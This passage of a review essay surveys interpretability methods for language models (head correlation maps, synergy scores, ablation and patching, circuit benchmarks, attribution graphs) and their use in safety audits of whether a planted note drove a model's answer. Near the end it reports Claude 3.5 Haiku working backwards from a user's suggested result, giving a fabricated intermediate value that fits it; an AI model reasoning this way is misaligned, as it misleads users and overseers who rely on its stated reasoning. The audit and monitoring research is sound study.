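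They scored the match with *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 if a head's group gives no information about its role and 1 if groups and roles correspond exactly. They also reported *purity*, the share of the 26 heads that were in the most common group for their role.

| Condition | Agreement between groups and roles | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, raw correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
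| Trained model, stream length removed | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Same design with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trained model, role labels shuffled | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |

Purity is a weak test, because an algorithm that put every head into one group would score a perfect 1. The agreement score is more informative. Shuffled labels are the fairer baseline for it, because they keep the trained model's groups and show how much agreement arises by chance with only 26 heads and seven roles. Against that baseline, the map recovered some of the circuit's organisation from text unrelated to the circuit's task, which is impressive for such a crude measure of activity.

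However, the score covers only the 26 heads in the circuit, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have used the map to pick them out from the other 118. Depth may also explain part of the match. Heads with the same role in this circuit tend to be in the same or neighbouring layers, and heads in the same layer tend to correlate because they share an input. Grouping the heads by depth alone might therefore have recovered some of the roles. The low score with random weights counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the activity of different layers may become distinct only through training. Shuffling the labels only among heads at similar depths would be a good test.

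Even a perfect score would have shown which heads do similar jobs, not where each head sends information. Li and colleagues present the maps as a source of hypotheses and accept that correlations cannot distinguish a direct interaction from a shared influence further down the network.

### The synergistic core

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry information jointly. They gave models prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and recorded the length of every head's output vector while the model generated 100 tokens. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much information the two lengths at one token give about the two lengths at the next. They divided this information into 16 parts and used two of them, *persistent synergy* (information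 available only from the two heads together, at both tokens) and *persistent redundancy* (information available from either head alone, at both tokens).

They then ranked each head by its average synergy with all the others and by its average redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers tended to be synergistic, and those in the early and late layers redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. It also appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the researchers compared *experts* instead of heads. Experts are alternative feed-forward blocks, and the model chooses among them for each token. The researchers point out that the human brain is arranged similarly, with redundancy in the regions that handle sensation and movement and synergy in the regions between them.

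To test whether the architecture alone produces this pattern, they analysed Pythia-1B at successive stages of training. The pattern was absent at the earliest steps and emerged gradually, so it seems to depend on what the model learned. This control is useful, although it covers only one model.

To test what the synergistic heads do, the researchers also switched heads off one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The altered model read text that the intact model had written, so an early change in wording could not inflate later differences. Switching off synergistic heads first changed the probabilities more than switching heads off in random order. In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads. This lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics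 problems more than adding noise to random heads did, while adding noise to redundant heads lowered it the least.

A training experiment on a small mathematics model gave a more mixed result. With reinforcement learning, updating only the more synergistic half of the heads improved accuracy more than updating the redundant half or a random half. When the model learned from worked examples instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

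These experiments show that the synergistic heads are important to the model's output. They don't show that the heads route information to each other, because the researchers measured changes in the output and not in the other head of each pair. Two highly synergistic heads may each read the prompt independently and write straight to the output. Removing either would then damage the output even though neither sent the other anything. To test for routing, an experimenter would have to change one head and see whether the other changed. The synergy scores also lack direction, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues draw them as a network of links without arrows.

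The comparison with random heads does not rule out the possibility that the heads' layer explains the result. Most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, whereas the random heads came from the whole model. If damage to the middle layers is generally worse, any method that favoured those layers would have done well. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show whether the synergy score adds any information beyond the layer.

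The score also may not always measure combination. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which shares an author with the study, says that the study defines redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources individually give about the target. As with the two coin tosses in the section on transfer entropy, this definition can produce redundancy between independent sources, and it produces synergy too. For example, two heads might have lengths that are each high or low at random, independently of each other, and that stay the same at the next token. Of the 2 bits they give about the pair's next state, 1 counts as redundant and 1 as synergistic. When the calculation uses all 16 parts, persistent synergy is 2 bits. A pair can therefore score highly because each head's activity is steady, without the two combining any information.

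The same paper points out that the study measured synergy only within pairs of heads, so it could not detect information that three or more heads hold jointly. This limit and the doubt about the definition don't undermine the ablation results, but they make it uncertain why the ranking finds important heads.

### Functional networks of neurons

Brain researchers often use independent component analysis to divide a scan into sets of regions that are active together. The method treats the recording as a mixture of independent signals and tries to separate them, like separating voices recorded by several microphones. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied it to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in three language models. They counted each number in these outputs as a neuron, which gave 9,216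 neurons in GPT-2.

Liu and colleagues pooled 100 texts of each kind (news, encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and computer code) to find ten typical networks, then analysed further texts one by one to see whether the same networks recurred. They counted a match if the overlap was greater than 0.2, where 1 means that two networks contain exactly the same neurons. In GPT-2, nearly every network recurred many times. In the largest model, ChatGLM3-6B, they found only 19 matches in total, and 34 of the 40 combinations of network and text type had none. They suggest that larger models split their processing more finely, so that ten networks are too few. This is possible, but the simpler explanation is that these networks were not stable in the larger model.

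In an ablation test on GPT-2, the researchers silenced all ten networks, which together made up fewer than 2% of the neurons, and compared the effect with silencing a random 15%.

| Task for GPT-2 | Intact | Random 15% silenced | Ten networks silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Sorting news articles by topic | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
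| Judging whether two sentences mean the same | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

The number of silenced neurons cannot explain these differences. In the news task, silencing one network of 36 neurons lowered accuracy to 57.5%, while silencing another of 72 barely affected it. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping only the neurons in the networks and silencing the rest. With a finer division into 512 networks, GPT-2 sorted the news as accurately as before using only 1,606 of its 9,216 neurons.

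Some neurons matter far more than others, but silencing them doesn't show what they do. In Qwen2.5-3B, silencing the ten networks reduced accuracy to zero on five of seven tasks. Several of these tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored well above zero. The model must have stopped giving usable answers, and Liu and colleagues confirm that it could no longer produce coherent text. This looks like general damage to the model rather than the loss of a particular route. It would also help to know whether a simpler ranking, such as by how much each neuron's output varies, would have found the same neurons.

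Like the correlation map and the synergy scores, these networks have no arrows, and common input alone could produce them.

### What a model with random weights can rule out

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time reported brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some points passed by chance. Testing all 10,296 pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small without this correction would cause the same problem. With a 5% false positive rate, about 500 pairs would appear linked even if no links existed.

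*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has similar problems. For example, the language model BERT appeared to represent whether film reviews were positive even when all its weights were random. Correcting for the number of tests would remove some results of this kind. For harder cases, the paper recommends comparing each finding with a *null model*, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. The obvious choice is a network of the same design with random weights.

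The comparison yields an ordinary significance test. If an analyst applies the same method to B random networks and k of them score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's activity. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already present in the token vectors and survives passing through random layers. A probe on Pythia-160M that predicted the location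 of places from their names also worked fairly well on the token vectors alone, but in the final layers it did clearly better on the trained model than on the random ones.

The statistical studies of language models differ widely in whether they used such controls.

| Study | What it measured | Direction | Untrained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barham | Transfer entropy between components | Yes, by definition | Not stated in the abstract |
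| Li and colleagues | Correlation between heads' lengths | None | One model with random weights |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Synergy and redundancy in pairs of heads | None | Early stages of training in one model |
| Liu and colleagues | Neurons that vary together | None | None reported |
| *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* | Regression between heads' keys | Only the order of layers | Random weights and early stages of training |

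The test on GPT-2 Small used only one random network, so the formula cannot give a p-value below 0.5. Li and colleagues based their significance tests on shuffled labels instead. The gap between 0.41 and 0.05 makes it unlikely that random networks would often match the trained one, but testing a few dozen more would have settled the question with little computation.

Liu and colleagues did not test a network with random weights. This weakens their ablation results less than their claim that models contain brain-like networks, since silencing random neurons is a reasonable control for the claim that certain neurons are important. The method used to find the brain-like networks always divides a recording into as many components as the analyst requests. Running it on a random network would show how often such components recur when the model has learned nothing.

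However, passing the random-weight test does not show that a method has traced routing. Keys from different heads in the same layer predicted one another far better in the trained model than in a random one, yet no information passed between those heads. The test showed that training had produced the relation, but not that one head influenced another. The test is also weak because a transformer with random weights still moves information and its later heads respond to earlier ones, so a method that reports directed connections in such a network might be correct.

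Every ordinary transformer provides a better null for routing. Heads in the same layer cannot influence one another at the same token, and on a fixed text no head can influence an earlier layer. An analyst could run a method on all pairs of heads and count how many of these impossible connections it reports, which would directly estimate the false-alarm rate for these pairs. The rate would probably be high for an analyst who read the correlation map as a map of influence, because correlations within layers are strong.

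*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also considers comparison with random networks a weak test. Its deeper concern is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well, in which case no significance test can choose between them. However, it exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which is the purpose Li and colleagues claim for their maps.

### Predicting behaviour without finding its cause

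Besides tracing influence, an observer might use a recording to predict a model's behaviour. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) challenged the view that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour. They trained small transformers to judge strings of brackets and found that observation alone could predict how the models would treat unfamiliar strings. Several of the same researchers expanded the work in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025).

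In the larger study, the researchers trained 270 models with one to three layers. Every string in the training data either was properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify all the training strings correctly by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Some models rejected these strings, consistent with the nesting rule, and others accepted them, consistent with counting. A small group judged strings by the first bracket alone.

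An observer could make a good guess about which rule a model would follow before looking at the unfamiliar strings. On familiar strings, some models had an attention head at the end of the string that consistently distinguished positions where the nesting had broken down from those where it had not. These models were much more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. The researchers found a similar pattern in 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions. Models with heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", were more likely to use the sentence's structure instead of moving the first auxiliary.

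They then tested whether these heads caused the behaviour that their presence predicted. In the bracket models, they forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Models that had one type of nesting head on the unfamiliar strings became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if the head supported it. Models that had another type became better at applying it, so those heads had been hindering use of the rule that their presence predicted. In the question models, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

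This is a success for observation, and it shows that a statistical sign can be reliable without being a cause. It also shows the danger of treating such a sign as evidence of the route information takes. An analyst who saw a head tracking the nesting in a model that followed the nesting rule, and naturally concluded that the head supplied the information behind the model's answers, would have had it backwards for one type of head. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports a related problem in its own bracket models. In one that copied its input with more than 96% accuracy, every attention pattern that looked meaningful was misleading, because a transformer can copy through the residual stream without using attention.

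Li, Kaufmann and colleagues also report that evening out the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The models may have had backup mechanisms that worked only on familiar input. An ablation that seems harmless in testing is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing.

The predictions depended on having hundreds of models whose behaviour the researchers could check, and on knowing in advance which two rules to distinguish. The researchers acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real models. To use the same approach on the multiple-choice question, a tester would need many comparable models, some known to follow hints like the note and others known to ignore them. The tester might then find a pattern of activity that shows which models tend to follow hints. The pattern would not show whether a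 particular answer came from the note, because a model that usually follows hints may still have worked out option 3 without it.

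## Experiments that alter a language model's activity

Changing the activity of one part of a model and rerunning the model can reveal causes that recordings alone don't establish. These experiments are the natural standard for judging the statistical methods, provided their results are sound.

### Four interventions on one prompt

Suppose the tester prepares two versions of the multiple-choice question. The note recommends option 3 in the original and option 2 in the alternative, and nothing else differs. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let Y be the logit of "3" minus the logit of "2", and suppose Y is 4 on the original prompt and −2 on the alternative. Changing the recommendation then has a total effect of 6 on Y. The tester suspects that this effect passes through H, a head in layer 9, at the position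 where the model answers.

*Ablation* removes H's output. The tester runs the original prompt, sets H's output to zero or to its average over many texts, and lets the later layers recompute:

effect = Y(original) − Y(original, H removed)

If Y falls from 4 to 0.5, the effect is 3.5, so the answer depends on H. But H may have been supplying the model's own work on the question rather than the note's recommendation.

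*Activation patching* replaces H's output on one prompt with its output on the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three runs this requires. The experimenter records the activity on each prompt in the first two runs and makes the swap in the third.

effect = Y(original) − Y(original, H from alternative)

If Y falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 3, which is half the total. The two prompts differ only in the recommendation, so this is evidence that the recommendation reaches the answer through H. Researchers call this direction *noising*. In *denoising*, the tester starts from the alternative prompt and inserts H's output from the original.

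*Path patching* makes the swap along one connection. Suppose the tester thinks that H gets the recommendation from G, a head in layer 5. The residual stream is a sum, so the tester can subtract G's output on the original prompt, add its output on the alternative, and feed the result only to H. Every other component receives the original stream.

effect = Y(original) − Y(original, H receives G's alternative output)

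*Attention knockout* stops one position from attending to another. The tester sets the answer position's attention weights on the note's tokens to zero, in some or all layers, and rescales the other weights so they still add up to 1.

effect = Y(original) − Y(original, answer position cannot attend to the note)

If Y doesn't change, the recommendation may still have reached the answer through a third position. An earlier head could have copied it to the end of the question, where the answer position can still read it.

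All four test whether changing A changes B on this input, but A differs:

| Intervention | What the tester changes (A) | What responds (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Everything H writes | The answer |
| Activation patching | The part of H's output that depends on the recommendation | The answer |
| Path patching | What H receives directly from G | The answer, by way of H |
| Attention knockout | Everything the answer position reads from the note's tokens | The answer |

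To find out whether G influences H, the tester would patch G and measure the change in H's output. Most published experiments measure only the model's answer, so they show which parts affect that answer but not which parts pass information to each other.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose that inserting H's original output into the alternative run raises Y only from −2 to −1, an effect of 1 instead of 3. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the difference is an interaction between H and everything that bypasses it:

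interaction = Y(original) − Y(alternative, H from original) − Y(original, H from alternative) + Y(alternative)

Here it is 4 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 2. It measures how much H's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one has no effect, whereas denoising one restores the answer completely. If the model needs both, the results are reversed. Redundancy and synergy therefore complicate interventions, as they do transfer entropy, but an experimenter can detect the problem by patching in both directions.

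The size of the interaction depends on the choice of alternative prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the two directions ranked the attention heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed in whether one word was singular or plural. When the model had to complete the sentence about Anna, Ben and the keys, the correlation was 0.919 if the alternative prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 if it changed more. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15. The interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activity, so it is better to change only the detail being tested.

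### Clustering heads, then ablating the clusters

Patching every head separately takes many runs, so a recording that suggested which heads to test would help. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tried this on three language models with about a billion active parameters each. For 2,000 texts, Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight at the position where the model makes its prediction, and marked it as high or low relative to that head's median. Xu then fitted an Ising model, a tool from physics, to estimate how strongly two heads tend to be high together given the states of all the other heads. An algorithm grouped the strongly linked heads into clusters.

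For each test, Xu chose one cluster, partly based on an existing classification of heads by where they attend, and set the outputs of its heads to zero. As a control, Xu did the same to five random sets of the same number of heads. The table shows the change in *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Removing a real circuit should raise the loss.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random sets |
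|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, texts in which the cluster appeared | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

The clusters in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B passed, though Xu calls the 25-head result weak. Removing the nine heads from Pythia barely changed the loss but reduced accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1%, so measuring only the loss would have been misleading.

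OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek V2 Lite. On natural text, its clusters of heads had almost no relation to the existing classification. The study then sorted the texts into four groups by which experts the model had used, and clustered the heads again within each group. In one group, agreement with the classification rose to 0.191, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten random divisions of the same texts averaged 0.085, and none reached 0.191. The result was 3.05 standard deviations above chance, yet removing the cluster improved the model's predictions.

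These two findings are compatible. The 3.05 standard deviations show that heads of the same type tend to be active together, which could happen because they respond to the same input. The ablation measures what the model loses without them. The clustering looks the same whether heads that share an input are useful, redundant or harmful.

The OLMoE failure is less clear-cut than Xu suggests. On the texts in which the cluster appeared, removing it also lowered the logit of the correct token by 1.52, more than removing the random sets did. Xu describes this as another change in the wrong direction, but under Xu's criteria a falling logit counts as damage. Removing random heads from OLMoE also improved the loss, so the model may respond oddly when a head's output is set to zero. Xu tried no other kind of ablation and tested only one mixture-of-experts model.

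The passing results also need some caution. With five random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, however many standard deviations separate the cluster from the controls. On the artificial sequences, the intact OLMo 1B predicted the right token only 1% of the time, so it had little ability for the removal of heads to damage. The cluster also passed that test even though the five heads removed were all in the first layer and so could not have sent anything to one another.

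Xu found the same mismatch between heads' attention patterns and their function in versions of the models saved earlier in training. After 2 billion tokens, some of OLMo's heads did not yet show their later pattern of attending to the first token, but removing them already reduced accuracy. After 1 billion tokens, some of Pythia's heads attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them did no damage. An attention pattern can therefore appear before or after its function.

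### Heads that make up for a missing one

Removing a head can have little effect because later heads change their output to compensate, which researchers call the Hydra effect. The circuit that completes the sentence about Anna and Ben contains *name mover* heads, which copy the right name to the output, and *backup* heads, which take over if the name movers fail. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched these groups in GPT-2 Small. The ordinary method gave an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which made the backups appear to contribute most.

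Their remedy, which resembles Ay and Polani's information flow, holds some of the later components at their original values during the patch so that they cannot react to it. The experimenter rarely knows which components would react, so the method averages over many random choices of which to hold fixed. With this method, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

This correction makes a large difference to one well-known circuit but a small one on average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built JuntaLearner, which searches for sets of heads with a large joint effect. Across three models and five tasks, with one setting per model, it scored 0.65 on a measure of how much damage patching its top-ranked heads did. Ordinary patching of single heads scored 0.64. Holding all the later heads fixed lowered the scores in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B. The clearest gain was in speed on the largest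 model, where the search took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

Even a correct score for every head would not give the effect of removing several together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that patching the circuit's 26 heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the gap between the right and wrong names by about 4.7 logits, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Some of the other 118 heads must therefore have been reducing the gap when only the circuit was patched.

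If removing H leaves the answer unchanged, the tester could remove H together with its suspected backups. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and removing enough of the model will damage any answer.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Compensation is a special case of *overdetermination*, in which any one of several routes is enough to produce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes overdetermination as the main weakness of causal methods, because an experimenter who finds one sufficient route may mistake it for the only one.

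Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations for the behaviour of a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and called a circuit perfect if it still gave the right answer on all the test data. They found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they listed the logic gates its neurons could be computing, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations.

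The number of valid circuits grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to compute several gates at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also have to compute far more, so these two trends don't predict how many circuits they contain. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were toys. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone.

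Evidence from real language models supports the same conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt, and only how often those tokens occurred in the training data varied. Their algorithm removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold.

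The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found with only one kind of token also helped with the others. A core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeating the search on new tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits. The tests did detect a real difference in processing in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules. A difference between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model works in two different ways.

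Many researchers evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that their search rejected. The same study found that this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. An experimenter may therefore have found the right heads without knowing where they send their information.

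Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to hold that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls the model's behaviour. For example, if changing the note changes the answer, the tester has established influence without choosing among 85 diagrams. But such an explanation is not enough for an overseer who wants to block the note by disabling one route, because another route may carry it just as well.

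In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) respond by searching for different sufficient sets. They multiply each head's output by a gate, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust all the gates together so that the model predicts the right text. They do this twice, once pushing the gates slightly towards 1 and once slightly towards 0. The gates of heads that help with the task stay near 1 both times, those of heads that interfere stay near 0, and those of irrelevant heads move in the direction of the push.

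The results varied with the random starting point. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads helped with syntax tasks in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.4% did so in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. A head's role therefore depends on which other heads are active, and a single run can miss most of the heads that might take part. Heads identified by activation patching also tended to score highly, which is reassuring because the two methods work differently. But the dials control a head's whole output, so they don't show which later component uses it.

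### Unnatural states and better controls

An intervention can also put a model into a state that it would never reach on its own. The later layers learned to work with a head's usual outputs, and zero may not be one of them. Kadem and Zheng (2026) say in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that replacing the output with its average reduces this risk. Activation patching reduces it further by using an output that the head produces on another prompt. The combination is still artificial, because H now indicates option 2 while the heads around it indicate option 3.

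The problem becomes more serious when experimenters patch only some directions within a component's activity. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that such a patch can activate a "dormant" pathway that the model does not normally use. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed prediction and control. That reply is good enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help a tester who wants to know how the model reached an answer it has already given.

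Formal hypothesis tests can catch some of these errors. An experimenter can compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size, preferably from the same layers, or run the same search on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a set of tests by Shi and colleagues (2024) as the closest that existing work on circuits has come to good practice. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary. If two circuits both pass, these tests provide no basis for choosing between them.

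None of these weaknesses gives observational methods an advantage. Conditional transfer entropy also misses influences when components are redundant, and researchers working from a recording can't silence the backup component and measure again. A positive result from a carefully matched patch is still the best available evidence that a component influenced an answer, though a negative result from a single patch is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

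### Benchmarks with known answers

To find out how often a method identifies the right connections, researchers need transformers whose circuits they already know. One source is Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into transformer weights. The program specifies what each component does, so researchers can score a method against it.

Compiled transformers are probably too easy as test cases. Tracr stores each of a program's variables in its own part of the residual stream, which keeps components from interacting as they do in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, checked all 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench collection and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A method could do well on these and still be unable to handle backup heads. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight model–task pairs to InterpBench, also derived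 from compiled programs, to test whether a method trained on some known circuits can find others.

Researchers can also score a method against circuits that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 Small. By this standard, *IBCircuit* (2026) did better than its competitors on the task with two names but worse than an older algorithm on a task about comparing numbers. But the reference circuits came from interventions, so they may share the errors of the methods being tested.

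The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on ordinary models and on a transformer trained to use a specified circuit to complete the sentence with two names. Each method ranks the transformer's connections, and its score is the chance that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5.

Ordinary models have no such answer key. For these, MIB keeps only a method's top-ranked connections, patches all the others with activity from an alternative prompt, and calculates

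faithfulness = (Y of circuit − Y with everything patched) / (Y of full model − Y with everything patched)

A circuit that reproduces the model's preference exactly scores 1. MIB calculates this score for circuits of ten sizes and reports two summaries, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) also uses. One is the average faithfulness, where higher is better, and the other is the average distance from 1, where 0 is best. The table gives the 2025 scores for four approaches, with distances for the two-name task.

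| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Distance, Llama 3.1 8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate of patching (EAP-IG-activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | Not run |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Exact patching ranked connections best on GPT-2 Small but worse than guessing on the known circuit, even though it computes each connection's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. The method was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

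More recent scores on ordinary models are much higher, at least on the first summary. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report in *Matryoshka attribution* that their method led the official leaderboard in September 2026, with an average faithfulness of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A perfect copy of the model would score 1, so these circuits must favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues point out that the measure has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits.

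The order changes on the other summary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added up 1 minus the distance over MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, so a perfect method would score 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka attribution 1.0. The best method therefore depends on the goal. Someone who wants a small part of the model that performs well might choose Matryoshka attribution, but distance is the better measure for an overseer, who wants to know what the model did, including which parts made its answer worse.

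Neither MIB's 2025 results nor the comparisons in *Matryoshka attribution* and *Slaying the Hydra* include scores for Granger causality, transfer entropy or DCM. The most similar method tested is information flow routes, which observes the model without altering it and counts a connection as active if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input. It scored 0.71 on the model built to have one clean, known circuit, matching one of the gradient methods, but did worse than a random ranking on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model.

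Scoring the brain methods on MIB would not be difficult, because the benchmark requires only a number for each connection. Transfer entropy or conditional Granger causality would provide that number after the analyst decided what to treat as time, and layer order would determine the connection's direction. A good result on the known circuit would justify trying the method on GPT-2 Small, where patching can check every connection it reports.

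## What safety audits can use

Even if a method scores well on a benchmark, a tester can't tell from that score whether the note led to a particular answer. The tester needs a method that works on a single response, has a known error rate, handles unusual prompts, and takes little enough computation for routine use.

### What an overseer needs

Granger causality and transfer entropy describe how components vary together over many tokens or texts. A connection that carries the note's recommendation on only one prompt in a thousand will barely affect the average. Analysts can split transfer entropy into values for single moments, but they still have to estimate the underlying probabilities from many recordings.

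A tester also needs to know how often the method reports an influence that isn't there and how often it misses a real one. A false alarm wastes an investigator's time, while a miss could lead an overseer to approve a dangerous model. Testers have to measure these rates on systems and tasks similar to those under audit, because even among the evolved circuits the false-alarm rate more than doubled from one task to another. The rates should also reflect the choices analysts make. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which several research groups tested the same question on the same brain dataset and got different results.

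Unusual prompts matter because attacks and rare failures seldom resemble the text researchers use to test a method. As with the bracket models, a result that holds on familiar text may not hold on the prompts an auditor needs to check.

How long an audit method can take depends on the job. A tool that checks every response has to run in a fraction of a second, but an investigator might spend a day on one serious incident.

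The tester can change the note and see whether the answer changes, without looking inside the model. Internal tracing is more useful when the suspected cause is something the model computed itself, which the tester can't edit out of the prompt, or when the tester needs to know how the note affected the answer.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method for tracing single responses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that was then in commercial use. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one token of the output. The researchers build it as follows:

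1. They train a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the imitation uses *features* instead, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
2. They run the prompt and add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the real model. They copy the attention weights from the real model and keep them fixed.
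3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then remove the weak contributions.
4. They group related features by hand and label the groups.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin. To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

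This approach avoids several problems that the brain methods have in a transformer. It calculates the contributions directly for one prompt, so it doesn't need a time axis or variation across many texts. Its main weakness is that it describes a "replacement model", as the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls it, and the real model may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

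Some of those tests are more informative than others. In this type of intervention, the researchers hold activity at its altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer are bound to match the graph's direct predictions. Effects on later features and on the output can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effects on the output as the most important check.

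### Working backwards from a suggested answer

One of their cases closely resembles the tester's problem. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote out its reasoning and gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

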